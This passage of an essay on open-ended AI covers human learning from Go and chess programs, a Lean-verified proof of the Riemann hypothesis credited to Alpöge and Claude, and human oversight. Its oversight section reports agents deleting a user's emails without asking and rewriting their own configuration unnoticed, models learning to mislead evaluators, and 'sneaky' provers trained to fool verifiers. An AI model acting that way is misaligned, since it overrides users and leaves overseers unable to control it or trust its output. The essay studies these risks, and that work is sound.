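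Chess players can follow this line once they see it, but the concept behind it is less legible. The researchers roughly describe it as involving better piece placement and exploiting weaknesses, and admit that it isn't obvious what unites the examples. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four without anyone naming it. People can evidently learn from an AI's examples before they can put the lesson into words. Dharna and colleagues note that newer models can explain their reasoning in English, which might make this kind of teaching easier.

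### A weakness that self-play left in place

Schut and colleagues represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles and study the part that only machines have. In Go, researchers have also found some knowledge that people have and machines lack.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The best won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo's search examined ten million positions per move. The attacking program is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect until it is too late. Human experts learned the method and, without a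 computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training, and the resulting versions defended well against the original attack. But the team trained a new attacker that used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They then trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. At a lower search setting, the final defender lost 81% of games to a new attacker trained with under 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but ring attacks beat that too.

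Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to judge such rings correctly, because its opponent makes the same mistake. People can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences.

KataGo's training could count as novel and learnable with KataGo as the observer, since its play kept changing and its predictions kept improving, even though it still misjudged a shape that amateurs understand. Neither novelty nor learnability requires a system to explore every kind of position, and an observer inside the system cannot detect the kinds it never reaches. Strong human players could also have watched KataGo improve for years without noticing the flaw. Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent with a different goal.

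### How much of the skill reached people

None of these studies measured what share of the programs' skill people have acquired. Move quality rose by about 0.6 to 2 percentage points, depending on the study, but those figures don't measure the gap that remains. The grandmasters' rise from 25% to 47% was only on puzzles about concepts that had passed two filters. The Elo ratings suggest that the gap in Go is still enormous, and it would be hard to track by playing matches. If the best human rating rose by 100 points, the expected result against AlphaGo Zero would improve only from one win in about 1,600 games to one in about 900.

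Go and chess are also unusually favourable cases for human judges. Hughes and colleagues say that people find the programs' policies novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. The rules are short, every move is visible, and a player who doubts a new idea can try it and see who wins. OMNI's tasks and Picbreeder's pictures offered no such check. The judges were also exceptional, since nearly all the evidence comes from professionals who had spent their lives on the game. Even they needed to do more than watch superhuman play. Professional Go improved once players could consult a program at home, and the chess study needed a special extraction method and four champions' time.

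No one has yet tested the 2024 definition directly on these games by checking whether people who study successive policies get better at predicting later ones. KataGo's whole training history is public, so researchers could show players games from a series of versions and ask them to predict the moves of a later one, adding more versions each time. The horizon for each player would be the point at which extra versions stopped improving their predictions. Comparing amateurs with professionals would show how much the horizon varies with skill.

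## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can test a proof almost as decisively as Go players can test a move, because a program can check that each step follows from earlier ones even if nobody understands the argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. By 22 November several checking programs had accepted it, though Alpöge did not yet understand all of it.

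### What the hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large these errors can get.

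The link runs through the zeta function. For a number $s$ greater than 1, it has two equal forms:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The form on the right uses only primes, so the function carries information about them. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and study the points where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and are called "trivial". In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2, which would place them on one vertical line.

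Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part $\sigma$, its wave grows roughly like $x^{\sigma}$, where $x$ is the number counted up to. At a trillion, $x^{0.5}$ is one million and $x^{0.6}$ is about 16 million, so even one zero off the line would eventually make the formula much less reliable. If the hypothesis holds, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976 limits the error at a trillion to about 1.1 million. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, notes that the hypothesis holds for the first 10 trillion zeros. But there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them individually can't prove it.

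### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points of some kind can exist. It constructs a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity, meaning one repeated many times, at every such point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros when repeats count separately, so if it has a zero repeated ten times at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Detecting the repeats requires differentiation, and nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way.

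*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes long passages from Alpöge's statement. The statement describes a substitute for multiplicity, a chain of *theta lifts*, which are operations that turn one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another. Alpöge credits himself with steering the work to the right setting and Claude with the suggestion that he expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a weighted count of primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain about $\sqrt{X}$ links long, or a million links when $X$ is a trillion. The work took about six weeks. This division of credit is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude.

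In a footnote, he wrote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In particular, he has not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he judged it unreadable, so he published only a four-page note and the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

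### What a proof checker does

A simple example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. To prove it in a proof checker, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. If $a$ and $b$ are even, then there are whole numbers $m$ and $n$ with $a=2m$ and $b=2n$. Substituting gives $a+b=2m+2n$, which equals $2(m+n)$ by the distributive law and is therefore even by definition. The program checks each step against its rules, and if the author forgot to justify the arithmetic, it rejects the proof.

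Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean does this in two parts. A large part translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal language, and a small part called the kernel checks the result step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. The kernel is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, unlike a language model such as Claude, whose output is statistical.

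A proof can still pass the check without proving the advertised theorem. Its author may have stated an easier theorem or assumed something unproven, or the kernel may have a bug. In the summer of 2026, one such bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

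### The checks on Alpöge's proof

The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, answered all four in a joint statement on 21 November and said they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement.

Alpöge's code proves a statement that was already in Mathlib. It amounts to this:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

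The formula excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there and Lean has to assign it some value anyway. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on this formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Hughes and colleagues require an observer to fix the loss in advance, which guards against similar cheating. To rule out a swapped statement, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.

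Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the other checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives many of its details. The library's 175,187 files, with 17,374,215 lines in total, all compiled without errors. Its five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not assume the hypothesis as an axiom. Two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about 3. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached a limit on computing steps, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

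According to ENTER.CO, another rebuild, on an isolated machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. Two further runs with Lean's official kernel were still in progress on 22 November, although that kernel had already accepted every file separately. The con-leche checker and another called con-ron also have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. They therefore guard against a hidden flaw in Lean's logic, which would have been the most plausible way for an AI system to get a false theorem past all the other checks.

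Sutherland put the chance that anything is wrong at about zero, and serious doubt seems hard to justify. The result also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study, for example, the primes ending in 7. It does not cover every wider family of such functions (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

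### A checker is not an observer

A proof checker is not an observer in the sense of the 2024 definition, because it forms no expectation about the next proof and keeps nothing from the last one. It would run the same steps on Alpöge's files whether it had checked a million proofs before or none.

Suppose that someone insisted on treating the checker as an observer and set its loss at 0 for a proof it accepts and 1 for a proof it rejects. The loss for any given proof would then be the same after any history:

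$$\ell(t',T)=\ell(t,T)\quad\text{for all } t<t'<T$$

Learnability therefore fails for every sequence of proofs. Novelty fails too, because the loss can't go higher after a rejected proof, and it is always 0 in a sequence of correct proofs. The all-knowing expert in the toy example had the same score, but the checker needs no number theory to get it.

The checker's judgements are therefore narrow, but within their range they are far more reliable than those of the language and vision models that served as judges in the earlier cases. A developer could put a checker inside a system to discard invalid proofs, but the checker would accept a proof of $1+1=2$ as readily as one of the Riemann hypothesis. In this case people chose the target, and they had agreed for generations that the theorem mattered.

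Whether the proof is correct is thus a separate matter from whether it is new or whether anyone can learn from it.

| Question | Evidence by 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Very strong: several independent checkers accepted it, and the statement matches Mathlib's |
| Is it new? | No earlier proof had won acceptance; for the ideas, mainly Alpöge's own account |
| Can a model learn from it? | No direct test |
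| Can people learn from it? | Very little so far; some specialists had begun to write explanations |

Whether the proof is new depends on what the observer tries to predict. Someone predicting whether the hypothesis is true would have had almost no loss, because mathematicians had believed it for decades. Someone predicting when a proof would arrive would have done badly. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Nobody can yet work out the loss for an observer predicting the argument itself, since that would require reading the argument. The four-page note suggests that the proof contains at least one idea that specialists would not have guessed, but the note comes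 from one of the proof's two authors.

**Can a model learn from the proof?** Claude wrote most of the proof's final stages, but that is no evidence that it is better at the next proof, especially if its weights did not change in between. To test for learning, researchers could give a model half of the library's files and measure how many attempts it needs to prove theorems from the other half, then repeat the test with more files. None of the published checks did this.

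Even without such a test, the library makes some later proofs shorter. Number theorist Ken Ono estimates that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Their conclusions now need one fewer assumption. In the compression version of the definition, this counts as a kind of learning, because knowing the theorem shortens the encoding of whatever builds on it. But the benefit comes from the theorem alone, so a person who has never opened the library gets the same benefit by citing the theorem, and is no better at predicting how the next hard proof will go.

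### The rest of 2026

The definition concerns sequences, so a single proof can't be open-ended to anyone. The natural sequence to examine is the output of AI mathematics as a whole, which was long enough by November 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of another Millennium problem. In October it released hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

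CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a commentary by a mathematician with 45 years in the field, counts 722 papers in the October release and notes that OpenAI has already retracted some because of mistakes. (Understanding AI counts 706 results.) At one paper a day, a person would need almost two years to digest them all. The definition assumes that the observer has seen the artifacts so far, but at this rate no single mathematician can see them all. Limited memory stopped the reader in the Wikipedia example, but a mathematician here would run out of reading time first.

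Two manuscripts on the zeta function from that autumn show how much depends on the observer's loss. Both prove a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed boundary less than 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the manuscript dated 30 September puts the boundary at 7/8 and the one dated 5 October puts it at 11/12, which is a weaker result. The later paper adds nothing for an observer who cares only about the strongest known theorem, but it may be the better of the two for one who wants an argument to follow, because people had edited it for readability. Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct but that it was too early to tell whether it would help with the full hypothesis.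 Four weeks later Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis that he traces to Stepanov. It is unclear whether a reader of the two manuscripts would have found it any less surprising.

Five outside physicists spent about two weeks checking OpenAI's result on the Yang–Mills equations, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem asks for proofs that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, and the result covers only the first. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the reviewers confirmed that the roughly one million lines of Lean correspond to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page text, which OpenAI has not released.

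At 1,147 pages, that text is long but well within what a team could read, so length can't be the whole obstacle. The proof extends work that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which the physicist Edward Witten calls very complicated but free of obvious showstoppers. Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people could have followed this line of work all along, but too few made the effort.

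### Arguments over progress without understanding

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's release, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person could understand. HeadTopics summarises their answers.

Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that he would not count a 20-billion-token Lean file that nobody could read as a proof of the hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand, and that checking one's understanding with a proof is not the same as having it. By contrast, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought that high confidence in the result would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expected researchers to break the proof into parts and study them one at a time.

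The reactions to the real proof were similar but more heated. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that the point of mathematics is to ask "why?" and that the release "doesn't answer it at all". Tao said that people had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it, and compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes the riches and leaves the land barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports his remark alongside a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people "understand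 and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

Some of the praise also depends on people understanding the proof. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics once people understand it properly. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, compared a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone that would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Radziwiłł and Maynard both want an explanation, and they differ mostly in whether they judge the proof as it stands or by what it may become.

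Tao's image adds a claim about incentives that the other objections lack. Before November, a mathematician who found a new idea about the zeta function could hope to be the one to prove the hypothesis. That reward is gone, and people might put less effort into the field even though they still lack the understanding they wanted. In contrast, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued in the interviews that AI may become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. He has found language models to be patient teachers of existing material. Alpöge's footnote is a reason for caution, since he relied on a machine-written summary and could not tell whether what he had taken from it made sense.

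The dispute therefore turns largely on a factual question: whether people can come to understand this proof, given time and help.

### Not yet understood, or not understandable?

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote after the release that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet. In the earlier interviews, he had said that people might not understand a proof because it was badly explained or because it was too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. In the first case, he expected many mathematicians to work on it with AI's help. In the second, he thought the proof would only strengthen a belief that mathematicians already held firmly, and their work would go on much as before.

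At face value, the size of the proof points to the second case. Reading 250,000 pages at 20 pages every day would take 34 years. But those pages are a machine's first draft and may be wordier than necessary. The size of the Lean code is also weak evidence, because a proof people can follow may run to millions of lines in Lean. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. Andrew Wiles's original paper is 129 pages long, and specialists understand it. At the same rate of about 100,000 lines per page, Alpöge's library would correspond to a paper of around 170 pages. This comparison is very crude, because much of the Fermat library proves background results that Wiles could simply cite, and the share of such results in the Riemann library may be different.

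In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Four other mathematicians cut the number to 633 in the 1990s, but Tao points out that there is still no conceptually clear proof. People understand why checking the configurations is enough, but their best explanation of why the theorem is true is that every configuration passes.

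The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. After four years, a panel of twelve referees declared itself 99% certain, according to Xataka. Hales then organised a formal check, which ran from 2003 to 2014 and removed the remaining doubt. Before that check, people knew the plan of the proof but distrusted its details. With Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they can trust every detail but have only a four-page sketch of the plan.

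Neither precedent settles this case. The four-colour proof has resisted simplification for 50 years, but its difficulty lies in a long list of separate cases. The passages of Alpöge's statement that thezvi quotes instead describe a chain of theta lifts that imitates a known argument, and Alpöge expects a massive simplification, "likely immediately". He may well be too optimistic, since he admits that he doesn't know parts of the mathematics. But if his description is roughly right, experts in automorphic forms have a familiar place to start.

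By 23 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the computer checks and found no errors, had published a draft explanation for colleagues. Researchers were trying to turn the code into shorter accounts that specialists could follow, according to Techno-Science (2026). Alpöge says he means to understand the argument and "to write it properly". Three days is too short to judge these efforts. A useful sign of progress would be a mathematician reading such an account and then proving something new with the method, without going back to the Lean files.

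Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may already have written a different proof, which he worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft, "The Music of the Primes", on his blog. The draft addresses Hecke L-functions, a wider family that includes Dirichlet's, so a successful proof would establish more than Alpöge's code does. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate and had been reading the draft for months, told the New York Times that it was credible and had no major gaps. He had planned to work on the text with Masullo for another year, but said it was released early because silence would have reinforced the idea that human creativity needs AI.

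Specialists can read the draft, but nobody can yet vouch for it, while the reverse is true of the Lean proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Masullo himself calls it "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". On page 522 he left himself a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie.

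## Proposals to keep people as the observer that counts

Professional Go players kept learning from programs far stronger than them. Nobody yet knows whether people can learn from the Riemann proof in the same way. Hughes and colleagues had already asked in 2024 what should follow if people fall behind. Their definition lets anyone or anything be the observer, but they call human observers "pre-eminent", partly because AI research aims to produce things that people value, and partly for safety.

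### The argument for putting people first

Hughes and colleagues argue that, for safety, people must be able to guide an open-ended system and sometimes stop it, which requires them to at least partly understand what its new artifacts mean. As the artifacts grow more complex, people lose that understanding and can no longer give informed oversight. The system is then no longer learnable to people, so it is no longer open-ended to them either. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building should "bring human observers along with it".

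The step about the label follows from the definition, but the conclusion about what to build is a value judgement, which no definition can supply. In the toy example of growing devices, the sequence stops being open-ended to the ten-part person at device 12, but device 13 still arrives and can still affect the world. A developer who cared only about what a machine could learn would not contradict the definition. The case for slowing or redesigning such a system therefore rests on the earlier claims that people need to oversee it and must understand it to do so.

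Those steps are plausible, but an observer can find a system learnable without understanding it. Learnability concerns prediction under a chosen loss function. If that function counted only the number of parts, the person could predict device 30 perfectly without knowing it was a weapon. A reader who forgets what a derivative is may no longer find Wikipedia learnable, but this puts nobody in danger. A system that did the same harmful thing every day would be fully predictable, and so not open-ended to anyone, but it would still need oversight. A drop in learnability is a useful warning only if the loss function covers what the artifacts can do to people.

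Hughes and colleagues also think that understanding is not enough. An open-ended system often has no stated objective that people could change, and in a field as broad as mathematics it might end up producing obscure theorems. They want such systems to draw people's attention to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. That requires a good model of what people would find important, but the language models that rated unfamiliar mathematics problems predicted human interest poorly.

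### Seven risks and a definition with two observers

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopts the 2024 definition and derives risks from it. Its introduction describes open-ended AI as producing artifacts that are novel and learnable to humans, but its formal definition does not mention humans. It defines an observer as anything that turns the artifacts so far into a predictive state $M_t$, which assigns probabilities to later artifacts.

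If $h(A_{t'})\ge 0$ is the harm that a future artifact $A_{t'}$ would do, the estimated risk at time $t$ is

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t]$$

An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold $\epsilon$. Safety certification fails if one artifact is acceptably safe and a later one is not. Sheth and colleagues use this to argue that nobody can permanently certify an open-ended system, because later artifacts may not resemble the ones an inspector has approved.

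That conclusion seems right, but the formula leaves out the worst case, in which the observer wrongly estimates that the risk is low. Both estimates come from the same state $M_t$, so the formula describes an observer who can already tell that the later artifact is too risky. It also matters who makes the estimate, because if $M_t$ belongs to a model, an artifact can count as acceptably safe even when no person can check the calculation.

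The first risk they list is unpredictability, which they derive from the novelty condition. The others are loss of control as old guidance goes out of date, misalignment with human values, difficulty tracing how an outcome arose, wasted resources, harm to society, and unavoidable trade-offs. To illustrate the resources involved, they cite the FunSearch system, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins.

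The derivation of unpredictability leaves out the other half of the definition. An overseer can keep watching, and learnability guarantees that the overseer's forecasts of any given artifact improve. What matters to the overseer is how surprising an artifact still is just before it arrives, and neither condition limits that. In the original toy example, a machine that has seen every earlier device always lacks exactly one part of the next. Suppose instead that device $T$ adds $T$ new parts. The machine's loss becomes

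$$\ell(t,T)=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}-\frac{t(t+1)}{2}$$

This sequence is also novel and learnable, but just before device 100, the machine lacks 100 parts. An overseer could manage the first sequence by checking each device as it came, but in the second sequence each check would be harder than the last. The definition allows both sequences, so whether a real system becomes unmanageable is an empirical question.

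Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended AI is not yet widely deployed, and offer some recent incidents as precursors. An agent running on software called OpenClaw lost an instruction to ask first and began deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both were real failures of control, but neither involved an artifact that people couldn't understand. The first user knew what was happening but couldn't stop it, and nobody was monitoring the second agent. The incidents support the case for better monitoring and shutdown controls more than the argument about human understanding.

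The proposals include keeping people in the loop, requiring readable reasoning from the system, and limiting its actions in the real world until oversight improves. They also include layers of AI monitors, in which weaker monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger ones or to people. Some overseers might be open-ended themselves and evolve alongside the system. That may be the only way to monitor so much output, but people would then be observing the overseer's reports, and someone would have to check whether people can follow them.

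The proposal most directly relevant to human observers is a complexity budget, which limits how much artifacts may change from one to the next. In the toy example, this limit alone does not help, because the devices already change by only one part at a time and the person still loses track. Capping the total at ten parts would let the person keep up but would end the novelty. A budget works better for observers who lack time than for those who lack memory, since slower output gives people a chance to find a more compact way to remember what they have seen. This fits the paper's claim that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximised at once, which it illustrates with examples but does not prove.

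Sheth and colleagues ask policymakers to mandate audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, funders to pay for research on their risks, and companies to test their safeguards rigorously. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in science or medicine. They discuss the objection that open-ended systems may be inherently hard to constrain, and reply that early analysis can prevent failures and hasty regulation. This is a reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't show that the constraints would work.

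### Why the definition admits any observer

Hughes and colleagues had three reasons for not restricting the definition to human observers. They wanted it to cover systems that aren't centered on people, such as biological evolution. They also wanted to reason about systems that might exceed human abilities, and to ask whether a system could be open-ended to any observer at all, as they did with the noisy TV.

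A human-only definition would handle evolution badly, because life evolved for more than three billion years before anyone could study it. Either evolution would have become open-ended only when people began studying it, or the definition would need an imaginary person who had watched from the start and remembered everything. Superhuman discovery would be a worse problem. The definition would rule out open-ended progress beyond human understanding, so no experiment could test whether it happens.

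People also benefit from things before they understand them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, but they could see whether a fever fell. Mathematicians can cite a theorem without having read its proof if a proof checker has verified it. Such tests let people rely on an artifact without understanding it, at least for the purpose tested. Watching fevers would not have revealed that aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. The argument for human understanding is therefore strongest where outcomes are slow, irreversible or hard to measure, as in a redesign of the banking system.

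### Explaining and teaching

Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways to keep people informed. The first is interpretability, which means working out and explaining what happens inside a system. They expect current methods to require a formidable effort for every new domain. Other AI systems could write the explanations, which would have to grow more complex as the system did. In the limit, the explainer would need to be able to explain anything.

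Longer explanations don't help a person whose understanding is limited by memory. Someone who can hold ten parts in memory would benefit from learning to store two parts in each memory slot, but not from an accurate list of 25 parts. An explanation therefore has to be shorter than the artifact it explains, or organise it better, and such an explanation may not exist for every artifact.

The second way is to design systems that teach people as part of their purpose. The most encouraging precedent is the chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, though it was researchers who extracted the ideas afterwards. A system trained to teach would need a measure of success, and whether people feel that they understand would be a bad choice, although it is the easiest to collect. Sheth and colleagues cite research in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators.

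### Who learns when a person works with an AI explainer?

Hughes and colleagues accept companies and governments as observers, so a person with an AI explainer should qualify too. The pair studies the artifacts and makes a joint prediction. This seems an attractive way to keep a human observer, because the pair can follow a system for as long as the explainer can.

If the ten-part person consults the machine with unlimited memory before every prediction, the pair's loss is $T-t$, the same as the machine's, so the sequence is open-ended to the pair forever. But the person has learned nothing since device 11, and anyone else could take their place without changing the score. If the machine also teaches the person to pack two parts into each slot, the person can keep learning up to device 21 without help, but the pair's loss does not change. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the pair's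 score who did the learning, and would have to test the person without the machine to find out.

With an AI explainer, some parts may be beyond every person involved, and then nobody can notice a wrong explanation. Alpöge was in this situation when he described parts of his own proof from a machine-written summary. One could object that people also depend on their colleagues' understanding, since nobody at an aircraft manufacturer understands the whole aircraft, and any engineer would predict the next model less well without their colleagues. But in a company, some person usually understands each part, and others can question that person.

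Even a person who learns nothing can contribute by choosing the loss. This keeps some human values in the process, but only as long as the person knows enough to choose well. For example, a student who has read nothing after Newton would not think to ask about entanglement.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to produce work that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They call solutions legible if people accept the correct ones and can't be fooled by incorrect ones that look similar. This is narrower than being able to follow and explain an argument, and they point out that it ignores how the model reasoned.

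The game involves a strong model, the *prover*, and a weak one, the *verifier*. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v$ be the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a solution is correct. The ideal has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem, $\pi(x)$ is correct and $v(x,\pi(x))=1$.
- Soundness: whenever any prover of the same type gives an incorrect solution $z$, $v(x,z)=0$.

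No neural network achieves this perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues trained towards it in rounds. Each round had these steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by provers from earlier rounds and known answers to the problems.
2. The prover receives a role at random. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
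3. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

In the version that worked best, the researchers compare each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a correct solution scores 2 above the average, its reward is 2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. If an incorrect solution scores 1 above the average, its reward is −1 in the helpful role and 1 in the sneaky role. Any solution at or below the average gets −1 in either role, so the prover has to be convincing as well as correct when helpful or incorrect when sneaky.

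In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. When the researchers trained the model only to get correct answers, its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, which is where checking matters most.

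After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were correct more often than the starting model's, and people judged them just as accurately. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The main results come from a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have made the solutions easier to follow, but the result suggests that people may be unable to follow work that an equally strong AI observer can check, and that the observer in training therefore has to be weak in roughly the way people are.

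This is the best evidence that training against a model can make a system's output easier for people to judge. But most adults can solve grade-school problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with artifacts beyond human ability. The method also needs known answers during training, which an open-ended system would not have for its discoveries. The contractors had only 45 seconds, and nobody tested whether judging earlier solutions helped them with later ones. The same training may also produce a model that is better at deceiving people. In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect over the rounds.

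### Separate solvers, translators and graders

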